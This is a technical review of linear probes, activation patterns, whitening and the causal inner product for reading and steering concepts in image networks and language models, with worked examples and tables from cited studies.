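To see how well the formula works on finite data, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels, using the layout of Wilming and colleagues' 8 by 8 images. The signal was in the two left corners and a distractor was in the two upper corners. The data were 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent random correlated noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, each with a different noise covariance. On each dataset, they trained logistic regression with no penalty, with a penalty on the absolute weights (L1) and with a penalty on the squared weights (L2). Recovery is the correlation between an estimate and the true signal pattern.

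| Estimate | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Pattern from any of the three decoders | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights had large values in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These values were so consistent across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant, so repeating an experiment does not protect against mistaking them for signal. The correlation with the label failed in the upper-left corner instead, where the distractor raised the variance and so lowered the correlation, although the signal was just as strong there as in the lower-left.

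The three decoders had very different weights but almost the same pattern. A pattern depends on the weights only through the scores, and two decoders can give nearly the same scores if their weights differ only along directions in which the data hardly vary. Multiplying by Σ shrinks those differences. The weights also changed more from one dataset to the next than the patterns did. Mehrafarin and Konstas found the same in language models. Retraining a probe on different parts of the data changed its weights noticeably but barely changed its pattern.

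In the simulation, 1,000 samples were enough to estimate a pattern in 64 channels. This is weaker evidence that the pattern is meaningful in real data, because the simulated data followed a linear forward model and nothing else was correlated with the signal. The covariance between the data and the label also did as well as any decoder's pattern, as expected from the identity for two classes.

Haufe and colleagues used the physics of the head as a partial check on real data. They took five minutes of existing EEG, recorded from 59 electrodes while a volunteer sat in a parked car with closed eyes, and used an unsupervised method to extract five components with a strong alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second). The data had no labels, so they could not compute a mean difference. Instead, they relied on the fact that a small patch of active brain tissue should produce a smooth field on the scalp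 that a single electrical source can imitate. The field of the best single source correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, and the sources lay in motor and visual areas where other studies had located such rhythms. For the filters, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.56, and the best sources all lay on the outer surface of the brain.

### Concept activation vectors in image networks

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can insert a concept into a picture and measure how the activation changes. Kim and colleagues had introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 as directions that point from activations without a concept to activations with it. The usual CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier, in other words a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replaced it with a pattern, which they obtained by regressing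 the activations on the label:

a = Cov(x, t) / Var(t)

where t is the concept label. They use the label itself instead of a decoder's score, so they don't have to train a decoder or choose a penalty. For a two-valued label, the covariance is Var(t) times δ, and the pattern is the mean difference. *Probing the Probes* (2025) accordingly defines the pattern-based CAV as the difference between the two class averages.

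Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in three sets of images. They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures among about 25,000 skin lesion photographs. They brightened 20 per cent of the X-rays in one age group among about 12,600 X-rays of children's hands. The third set was computer-drawn birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, while all other parts varied at random. For each image, they took the true concept direction to be the activation with the concept minus the activation without the concept.

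In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three image sets, the mean difference had a higher average cosine with the true direction than SVM weights did. The SVM weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The cosine comparison favours the mean difference almost by definition, because the true direction is the average change from inserting the concept, and a mean difference estimates that change. The result does confirm that the labelled images differed in little besides the concept, which is not guaranteed.

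Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to test whether a network relies on a concept. The standard test, TCAV (testing with CAVs), takes the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of the network's output and reports the share of images for which it is positive. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has little influence. The gradient gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate, so the vector multiplied with it should be a displacement. A classifier's weights are also sensitivities, so their dot product with the gradient has no clear meaning. In a two-dimensional example, the network's weights were (1, −1) and the concept moved activations along (1, 1), so the concept had no effect on the output. The mean difference correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the SVM weights gave a value that depended on the direction of the noise. For the birds, where the networks had to use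 the defining part, the mean difference produced the most extreme possible score in all three networks tested, while the classifier weights did so only in ResNet18.

The most practical test was model correction. Pahde and colleagues continued training each network with an extra penalty on the squared dot product of its gradient with the CAV, which makes the output less sensitive to movement along that direction. If the CAV is correct, the network stops relying on the timestamp or the brightness. They then measured accuracy on test images that all contained the artefact. The table compares the mean difference with the best of four linear classifiers (lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and SVM) in each case, which favours the classifiers.

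| Network | Artefact | No correction | Best classifier weights | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The mean difference did better in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. In ResNet18, however, removing the timestamp with the mean difference lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, while the classifier weights lowered it by at most 0.02. The mean difference also had a smaller advantage for artefacts already present in the original skin photographs. For band-aids, it raised VGG16's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, while the best classifier weights raised it to 0.78. It did not change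 ResNet18's accuracy, and it lowered EfficientNet-B0's from 0.82 to 0.79. Pahde and colleagues note that band-aids had little effect on those two networks to begin with, and that their automatic method for pasting band-aids into test images makes errors.

They still recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept, for instance in models that first score an image on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores.

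Concepts that occur together remain a problem for the pattern-based CAV. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if an artefact is more common in one class, the vector will point along a mixture of the artefact and the features of that class. The usual precaution is to take all the examples from a single class. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes more broadly that researchers fit each concept's vector independently of the others. The same problem arose with the two correlated signals above, where the pattern was (1, 0.5) for one decoder alone and (1, 0) when the model included both.

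### Nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder has no single weight vector to multiply by Σ, but one can still regress the data on its output locally. Kindermans and colleagues treated each neuron of VGG16 as a small linear decoder and estimated its pattern as the covariance of its inputs with its output, divided by the variance of the output. This worked well in the convolutional layers, but in the last layers it left much of the information about the output in the residual. A neuron that outputs zero for every negative sum only has to cancel noise when the sum is positive, so separate patterns for positive and negative sums worked better there. Their method, PatternNet, traces an output back to the image using these patterns in place of the weights. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, instead explain one prediction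 at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation of the network around one input, as LIME does, and then regresses the training examples on the approximation's output, giving more weight to examples close to that input. Regressing on the true label would explain the task instead of the network. On artificial images whose class depended on a combination of two shapes, PatternLocal located the relevant pixels better than the other methods they tested. When the shapes also moved and rotated in front of correlated noise, it still beat the other attribution methods, but simple edge detectors did as well or better. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the input, and it assumes that the same pixel means roughly the same thing in each of them, which is more plausible for brain scans than for everyday photographs.

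## In which coordinates are the probe and the pattern the same vector?

The best linear decoder and the mean difference are the same vector in whitened coordinates, where the noise has equal variance in every direction and no correlations. One coordinate then gives no information about the noise in another, so the decoder cannot use it to cancel that noise. The two vectors differ again when converted back to the original coordinates, because decoders and displacements are converted by different formulas.

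### Whitening the two-channel example

To whiten the noise, we compute

z = Σ_W^(−1/2) x

This matrix divides the component of x along each principal axis of the noise by the standard deviation along that axis. An axis with variance 100 shrinks by a factor of 10, and an axis with variance 0.01 stretches by the same factor, so the noise around each class average has variance 1 in every direction. Applying the matrix twice is the same as multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹.

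For the Gaussian example with two imagined hand movements, where δ = (3, 0),

Σ_W^(−1/2) ≈ [1.24, 0.92; 0.92, 3.92]

and the whitened mean difference is Σ_W^(−1/2)δ ≈ (3.71, 2.77). In whitened coordinates the noise covariance is the identity matrix, and multiplying by its inverse changes nothing, so the LDA weights are also (3.71, 2.77). The length of this vector, 4.6, is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations of the noise.

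To bring a displacement back, we undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ_W^(1/2):

Σ_W^(1/2) (3.71, 2.77) ≈ (3, 0) = δ

A decoder u has to keep its scores. Since u·z = u·(Σ_W^(−1/2)x) = (Σ_W^(−1/2)u)·x, its weights on the original channels are

Σ_W^(−1/2) (3.71, 2.77) ≈ (7.1, 14.3) = Σ_W⁻¹δ

The angle between the two is 63 degrees again. Someone who whitens the data, computes the mean difference and forgets to map it back ends up with a third vector, half-way between them:

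| Vector | Value | Angle from δ | Errors as a decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | (3, 0) | 0° | 7% |
| Σ_W^(−1/2)δ | (3.71, 2.77) | 37° | 3% |
| Σ_W⁻¹δ | (7.1, 14.3) | 63° | 1% |

In the original coordinates, the half-way vector is neither the best decoder nor the pattern. Its value is also partly arbitrary. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that requiring z to be white does not determine a unique matrix, because white data stay white after any rotation. For example, z₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)/√0.42 and z₂ = x₂/√0.15 are also white, and in these coordinates the mean difference is (4.63, 0). Mapping back from either version gives the same δ and the same Σ_W⁻¹δ. The symmetric matrix Σ_W^(−1/2) is a common choice because it moves the data least on average, as *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) proves in a study of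 electricity grids. Each whitened coordinate then stays close to its original counterpart, so a whitened vector is easy to mistake for one in the original coordinates.

Whitening with the total covariance Σ also works and needs no labels. The identity linking the discriminant and the mean difference implies that Σ⁻¹δ points the same way as Σ_W⁻¹δ. A language model usually has more coordinates than there are examples, so neither covariance estimate can be inverted until researchers regularise it.

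### The rule for any change of coordinates

Whitening is one case of a general rule. If an invertible matrix M changes the coordinates from x to Mx, then

- a displacement v becomes Mv, because M(x + v) − Mx = Mv;
- a decoder w becomes M⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of M times w), because (M⁻ᵀw)·(Mx) = w·x.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the rule for coordinate changes that also shift the origin. The shift doesn't affect a displacement, and adjusting the probe's constant b compensates for it. They also prove that no fixed method for computing a displacement from a probe's weights alone gives the same intervention in every coordinate system. Using w directly as the displacement is one such method, and it gives a different intervention in each system unless the systems differ only by a rotation.

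The covariance supplies what the weights lack. In the new coordinates it is MΣMᵀ, so the product of covariance and weights becomes

(MΣMᵀ)(M⁻ᵀw) = M(Σw)

which is how a displacement changes. Two researchers who record the same activations in different units would therefore disagree about w as a displacement but agree about Σw.

Cosine similarities between probes and mean differences also depend on the coordinates. In the two-channel example, whitening raises the cosine between the LDA weights and δ from 0.45 to 1 without changing the concept or the underlying data. A low cosine can therefore result solely from noise that is far from spherical. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the direction representing a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost at right angles, but that they must nearly align if both vectors have a length close to 1. If a displacement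 a raises the score by 1, then w·a = 1 and the cosine is 1/(|w||a|), so a small cosine requires at least one long vector.

An attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others, and the model's own coordinates for these vectors are not the natural ones. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by a matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every query–key dot product unchanged. In a standard attention head, the model still computes exactly the same function, but the cosines among its keys differ. This particular transformation does not affect the residual stream, where most probing and steering takes place.

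Yao and colleagues note that, with a penalty on squared weights, retraining a probe in new coordinates is equivalent to mapping the old one only if the change is a rotation, a shift or both. In ridge regression on the original coordinates, for example, the penalty turns the filter towards the mean difference. In whitened coordinates, the filter already points along the mean difference and the penalty only shortens it, so mapping it back gives the LDA direction at any penalty strength.

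### Carrying directions between language models

The rule matters more when the two coordinate systems belong to different models. Sadeghi and Becker tested it on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which gives six ordered pairs. They fitted a map for each pair by ridge regression on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, with no concept labels. In the rule for probes, the map from model B back to model A replaces M⁻¹. A probe carried from A to B is the set of weights that best predicts A's probe score from B's activations on the Wikipedia passages.

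They compared each carried direction with the target model's own, for truthfulness and for sentiment. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's AUROC above chance. Carried mean differences had 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. As a control, Sadeghi and Becker also carried each kind of direction by the other kind's rule:

| Direction | Cases | Right rule | Wrong rule |
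|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Into Gemma (4) | 86 to 91% | −10 to 17% |
| Probe | All others (8) | 81 to 91% | 62 to 87% |
| Mean difference | Out of Gemma (4) | 62 to 81% | −13 to 7% |
| Mean difference | All others (8) | 44 to 93% | 21 to 85% |

The right rule outperformed the wrong one in all twelve cases for both kinds of direction, and the wrong one failed completely in some cases involving Gemma. Gemma's mean differences are unusual because they steer but barely detect the concepts (AUROC of about 0.6). When transferred to the other two models with the probe rule, they still detected poorly and had almost no steering effect, whereas the displacement rule preserved the steering effect.

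A second control replaced the fitted map with the best rotation between the two models, for which both rules give the same vector. Probes carried by the rotation kept 80 to 95 per cent of their performance in ten of the twelve cases, and 57 and 76 per cent in the other two, which carried sentiment into Gemma. A rotation is therefore often enough for probes, and the wrong rule harms them because it shrinks directions it should stretch and stretches those it should shrink. Sadeghi and Becker did not test steering with the rotation.

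These results are good evidence that each kind of direction needs its own rule. They are weaker evidence that directions for reading a concept match across models better than directions for changing it, even though probes kept a larger share in 11 of the 12 cases. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on new neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the concept texts, so some of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps. AUROC also has a ceiling that hides losses in a good probe. Carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations, and on this measure they kept the larger share in nine cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

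### The causal inner product

The final step of a language model contains decoders that nobody had to train separately. The model has a vocabulary vector γ(y) for every token y, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(x·γ(y)), where x is the final activation. It follows that

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = x·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between two vocabulary vectors is a filter because its dot product with x shows which word the model prefers and by how much. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked which displacement corresponds to such a filter.

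They begin with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the concept has a linear representation, the differences within these pairs are all parallel, and their shared direction is the concept's filter, w. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A steering vector v for gender should raise the score of the gender filter without changing the score of any separable concept's filter w′:

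v·w > 0 and v·w′ = 0

The ordinary dot product between filters doesn't help us find v. Training depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same if we multiply every activation by M and every vocabulary vector by M⁻ᵀ. The angle between two vocabulary vectors could therefore have been almost anything.

Park and colleagues instead look for a matrix C that makes separable concepts orthogonal, so that wᵀCw′ = 0. They call wᵀCw′ a causal inner product. The same matrix turns a filter w into a steering vector v = Cw, which satisfies both conditions because v·w′ = wᵀCw′ = 0 and v·w = wᵀCw > 0.

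To find C without listing every concept, they assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about one concept through its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows C down to a family with one free number per dimension. The authors have no principle for setting these numbers and choose the simplest member, the inverse covariance of the vocabulary vectors:

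C = Cov(γ)⁻¹

An invented vocabulary of four words shows how this works. Let king = (0, 0), queen = (2, 0), roi = (1, 1) and reine = (3, 1). The gender filter is (2, 0) and the French filter is (1, 1). Adding the gender filter itself to x raises the log-ratio of "queen" to "king" by 4, but it also raises that of "roi" to "king" by 2, so the model drifts towards French. The covariance of the four vectors and its inverse are

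Cov(γ) = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25]

Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 5]

and the steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹(2, 0) = (2, −2). It raises "queen" over "king" by the same 4 and leaves "roi" against "king" unchanged, because (2, −2)·(1, 1) = 0.

This too is a form of whitening. If we multiply vocabulary vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and activations by Cov(γ)^(1/2), the filter and the steering vector become the same vector. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the whitened vocabulary vectors to study how separately a model represents different languages. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) applies the matching transformation to differences between activations.

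Haufe and colleagues' formula would multiply the same filter by the covariance of the activations, giving Cov(x)w. This product and the one with the inverse vocabulary covariance both change like displacements when the coordinates change, so we can't use the transformation rule to choose between them. A pattern includes whatever tends to occur with the concept, so if French texts were mostly about men, the pattern of the French filter would include some maleness. This describes the data correctly, but someone who wants to change only the language would not want the maleness included. The vocabulary covariance counts each word once, however often it appears in text, so this association doesn't directly affect it. The two products point in the same direction for every filter only if the covariance of the activations is proportional to the inverse covariance of the vocabulary vectors.

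Park and colleagues tested their choice on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts such as verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The filter for French versus Spanish, built from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender filter did not. To test steering, they used 15 prompts that the model would complete with "king". Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed how likely "King" was relative to "king". After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

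### Is the vocabulary covariance the right choice?

The most disputed evidence is that the vectors for separable concepts were nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), a critique aimed mainly at follow-up work on categories and hierarchies, argues that such results are trivial in high dimensions, where even random vectors are almost orthogonal. In the forum version of the critique, whitened random vectors from an untrained model showed the same geometry as vectors from a trained model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that this weakens the original claim.

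Related concepts had clearly non-zero causal inner products in LLaMA-2, as the theory allows. But two concepts that share words, such as "add" to "adding" and "adding" to "adds", would have a non-zero product even if every vocabulary vector were random. A comparison with the ordinary dot product is more informative. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product worked surprisingly well, though it gave the contrast between common and rare words a large overlap with many unrelated concepts, which the causal inner product reduced. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. The critique also does not apply to the steering test, since near-orthogonality alone would not make "queen" replace "king".

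*Concepts Whisper* (2026) tests whether whitening with the vocabulary covariance makes it easier to align a model's representations of two languages, as it should if that covariance sets the natural geometry. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening did not do measurably better than a control that stretched the space by the same amounts in randomised directions. This counts against the covariance as a general-purpose geometry, though aligning languages is a different task from changing one concept in one model.

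The three authors of the causal inner product have since moved away from a single fixed matrix. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, object that it controls the log-ratios between chosen words, whereas probabilities depend on all words at once. The ratio of "king" to "roi" can stay fixed while both lose probability to an unrelated word. Their method, dual steering, takes small steps Δx that solve

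Cov(γ | x) Δx = εw

where ε sets the size of the step and Cov(γ | x) weights each word by its current probability. Each step is thus an inverse covariance times the filter, as before, but the covariance changes with the context and has to be recomputed along the way. When the model is almost certain of the next word, the covariance is close to zero in most directions, so they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible. They prove that among all activations with a given probe score, the one that changes the model's output probabilities least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, lies on the ideal path that these steps approximate.

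In tests on Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2, dual steering and plain addition both produced the target concept, but dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less. On one prompt ending "to build and", plain addition of a probe for third-person verbs temporarily gave much of the probability to the word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain addition did better when the vector was a mean difference between activations, as expected, since such a vector is already a displacement. In that case it often preserved the overall probabilities of unrelated words, although their ranking could still shift. These comparisons do not measure how much dual steering gains over the fixed covariance. They also cover only the final activation, where the vocabulary vectors act directly on x. Most steering takes place in earlier layers,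 and Park and colleagues leave the geometry there to future work.

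## How far is a trained logistic-regression probe from the mean difference?

A trained probe's weights can point almost exactly along the mean difference δ or more than 75 degrees away from it. The angle depends partly on noise, because weights that cancel noise turn away from δ. It also depends on the penalty on large weights, the scaling of the coordinates and the number of training examples, which vary widely between studies. These three factors can make the angle large even when there is no noise to cancel, or keep it small when there is a lot.

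### Logistic regression and the linear discriminant

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(true | x) / P(false | x)] = (Σ_W⁻¹δ)·x + constant

because the terms that are quadratic in x are the same for both classes and cancel. Logistic regression fits a formula of exactly this form. With unlimited data and no penalty, its weights therefore equal the LDA weights, in length as well as direction.

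If the classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms remain and no linear score gives the correct probabilities everywhere. Logistic regression and LDA then approximate them differently. LDA uses only the averages and covariances, while logistic regression is influenced most by the examples that the probe predicts badly.

### What the penalty does

Suppose training minimises the average loss plus (α/2)|w|², so that a larger α keeps the weights smaller. Mehrafarin and Konstas train their probes this way and, as is usual, put no penalty on the constant b. At the best weights the derivative is zero, which gives

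w = (1/αn) × the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ over all n examples

yᵢ is 1 for an example with the concept and 0 for one without it, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the concept, so yᵢ − pᵢ is the probe's error on that example. Because b has no penalty, the errors across both classes add up to zero. The weights are therefore always a multiple of the difference between the two classes' weighted averages, in which examples with larger errors count more.

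A very strong penalty holds the weights near zero, so the probe gives every example the same probability, π, the share of positive examples. The error is then 1 − π for every positive example and −π for every negative one. All examples in a class count equally, and the formula becomes

w ≈ π(1 − π)δ/α

So a heavily penalised probe points along the mean difference. If the penalty also covered b, every probability would be close to one half, and the weights would point along πμ₁ − (1 − π)μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. This direction differs from δ unless the classes are the same size.

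If a linear boundary can separate the training examples, the weights keep growing as the penalty vanishes. All the errors shrink, but they shrink fastest for examples far from the boundary. Eventually only the closest examples influence the direction of w, which approaches the maximum-margin (widest-gap) direction that a support vector machine finds. Sadeghi and Becker mention this limit as a reason their results for directions computed from averages and covariances may not hold for trained probes.

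### From the discriminant to the mean difference

To study the range between the two directions, Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix to the within-class covariance:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ

This divides the component of δ along each principal axis of the noise by v + λ, where v is the noise variance along that axis. Where v is much larger than λ, the division is nearly the same as in LDA. Where v is much smaller, the divisor is about λ, so all low-variance axes are treated nearly alike. So w_λ corrects only for the strongest noise. When λ is very large, w_λ corrects for none of the noise and points along δ. When λ is close to zero and Σ_W has an inverse, w_λ is the LDA direction.

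Ridge regression on the label gives exactly this family of directions, because replacing Σ_W with Σ changes only the length of the resulting vector. Logistic regression gives nearly the same directions while its weights are small, because its loss is then nearly quadratic. The matching λ is α/(π(1 − π)), or 4α when the classes are the same size.

The four invented statements about cities, where δ = (2, 0), show how closely the two agree.

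| Penalty α | Logistic-regression weights | Angle from δ | Angle of w_λ with λ = 4α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Along (1, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | (0.35, −0.07) | 11° | 11° |
| 0.1 | (1.35, −0.84) | 32° | 36° |
| 0.01 | (2.97, −2.46) | 40° | 44° |
| Close to zero | Along (1, −1) | 45° | 45° |

Tokyo and Chicago have the same x₁ and opposite labels, and with the weakest penalties the errors on them are about three times those on Toronto and Hanoi. Weighting the statements in that 3 to 1 ratio moves the average of the true ones to (3.5, 1.5) and the average of the false ones to (2.5, 2.5), a difference of (1, −1).

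The effective strength of a given penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, the weights can halve without changing any score, which reduces the penalty term to a quarter. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the layers they used, τ was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A software package's default penalty may thus give a direction near δ in one model and a nearly unpenalised one in another.

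At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and a spherical one with the same total variance have equal influence. Averaging the two in this way goes back to Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis of 1989. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, as well as δ itself. In all three models, the directions that best detected truthfulness and sentiment in new examples had λ at or near τ, while the directions that steered best were closer to δ. The best value varied with the text used. For sentiment in LLaMA, it was 3τ with the first 120 words of a review and 32τ with the first 24 words followed by a set phrase.

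### Fewer examples than coordinates

With n examples in two classes, the deviations from the class averages span at most n − 2 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from too few examples has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews, so their estimate of Σ_W has no variation in more than 3,000 of LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions.

When Σ_W has no inverse, the family's direction still has a limit as λ approaches zero, but that limit is the part of δ at right angles to every within-class deviation, rather than the LDA direction. This happens because dividing by v + λ makes the components along axes with no measured variance far larger than all the others. In the four statements, all the deviations lie along (1, 1), so Σ_W has no inverse. Removing the part of δ = (2, 0) that lies along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1).

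The deviations no longer affect the score, so all the training examples in a class get exactly the same score, which statisticians call data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the maximal data piling direction, which projects each class onto a single point and places the two points as far apart as possible. This direction is the small-λ limit above, and it is also the maximum-margin direction if every training example lies on the edge of the margin, as all four statements do.

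Perfect separation of the training examples is weak evidence that a probe has found a concept's direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the positive and negative activations for some behaviours overlapped heavily along the mean difference, but barely or not at all along the LDA and logistic-regression directions. Those directions were fitted to the same 500 positive and 500 negative activations used in the comparison. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear boundary can separate 1,000 activations under almost any labelling, even a random one, so little or no overlap was to be expected.

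New examples usually do not pile up in this way. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) proves that they can when the number of coordinates grows without limit and the noise meets certain conditions. The limit λ → 0 is enough unless a few axes dominate the noise, in which case the result requires a negative λ and a further projection. Sadeghi and Becker found the best detectors at or near τ, which suggests that language-model activations at realistic sample sizes are not close to the case where λ → 0 is enough.

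The number of examples, n, also changes the angle between w and δ, even when the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance in all d dimensions. The true LDA direction is then δ, but the estimated covariance has some large and some small variances by chance, and inverting it gives too much weight to directions with small variances. For large n and d, the cosine between the unpenalised direction and δ is about √(1 − n/d) when n < d and √(1 − d/n) when n > d.

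| Examples | Coordinates | Cosine with δ, spherical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,192 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 0.43 |
| 41,000 | 4,096 | 0.95 |

The agreement is worst when the number of examples is about equal to the number of dimensions. With far fewer examples, the estimated covariance covers too few dimensions to turn the direction much away from δ, and with far more, the estimate is accurate. A penalty raises all these figures, so they describe the worst case.

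### Rescaling the coordinates

Before training, many researchers standardise activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, σᵢ. Mehrafarin and Konstas do this so that a few coordinates with high variance don't dominate the probe. Standardising doesn't change an unpenalised LDA direction once the weights are converted back to the original coordinates, but it does change a penalised one.

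In standardised coordinates, entry i of the mean difference is δᵢ/σᵢ, and a heavily penalised probe points along that vector. To use its weights on the original activations, one has to divide by σᵢ again, because a weight changes in the opposite way to a displacement. The end point of the family is therefore

wᵢ ∝ δᵢ/σᵢ²

which is the mean difference divided by the variances. This vector takes no account of correlations between coordinates, so no weight in it serves to cancel noise in another coordinate. It can still be far from δ. Suppose that the standard deviation is five times as large in half of the coordinates as in the other half, and that the class averages are equally far apart in every coordinate when measured in standard deviations. The cosine between δᵢ and δᵢ/σᵢ² is then 2/√(26 × 1.04), or 0.38.

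### Why the measured angles disagree

The weights of Mehrafarin and Konstas's 150 probes were far from δ, with typical cosines of about 0.3 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.2 in Qwen2.5-7B. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They trained logistic-regression probes on responses a model wrote when told either to report a past failure honestly or to deflect, and on responses it wrote when told to be either compassionate or dismissive. For compassion, the cosine between the weights and δ averaged 0.99 across the layers of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 across those of Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80.

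The studies differ in nearly every important respect. The last row of the table gives the small-λ end of Sadeghi and Becker's family, which is computed by formula rather than trained.

| Concept | Training data | Standardised? | Penalty | Cosine of weights with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that lead to the right answer | Single tokens, about 4,800 or more | Yes | Chosen by cross-validation | About 0.3 and 0.2 |
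| Compassion | Averages over responses to 50 prompts | No | Fixed | 0.99 and 0.98 |
| Honesty | Averages over responses to 50 scenarios | No | Fixed | 0.94 and 0.80 |
| Truthfulness and sentiment | Last tokens of 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews | No | Small λ | 0.25 to 0.46 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute their one low value, for honesty in Qwen, to overlap between the classes. They argue that when the classes overlap more, the boundary rotates away from the mean difference to classify more examples correctly. The formula for the weights supports this. If the classes are far apart, small weights can separate them, so the scores within a class are nearly equal, and so are the errors. When the errors are equal, the weights point along the mean difference. If the classes overlap, the errors differ more between examples, and the weighted averages move away from the unweighted ones. The reasoning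 states are also consistent with this explanation, since the probes ranked new ones with an average AUROC of only 0.84 and 0.80.

Class overlap along the probe's direction can't be the whole explanation, because Sadeghi and Becker's best probes detected the concepts almost without error and their cosines with δ were still low. Overlap along δ is more relevant. In their data, the mean difference was a much weaker detector than the probes, so a better direction could avoid a lot of noise along δ. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion data, the classes formed distinct clusters along a direction that was almost δ. Their design helped, because averaging over a whole response removes much of the variation between tokens, and the honest and dishonest instructions differed only in the closing sentence.

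The high cosines are less informative than they look because the sample was small. The 50 honesty scenarios gave about 100 averaged activations, each with 8,192 coordinates in Llama. With so few examples, even an unpenalised direction would have a cosine of 0.99 with δ if the noise were spherical, and only strong noise along a few axes could lower it much. A cosine of 0.94 is therefore compatible with a good deal of correlated noise that would show up in a larger sample. The lower cosines for sentiment must reflect real structure in the noise, because spherical noise would give at least 0.87 with 1,000 reviews, and Sadeghi and Becker measured at most 0.46.

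The low values for the reasoning states are harder to interpret. Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute them to noise cancellation, which is probably part of the reason, but their probes also used standardised coordinates, which alone can lower the cosine. Estimation error may also contribute. The smallest LLaMA training set had about 4,800 activations from only 117 questions, not many more activations than the 4,096 coordinates, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Retraining the same probes without standardising, at several penalties and sample sizes, would separate these causes, but none of the three studies did this.

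### Stability across training sets

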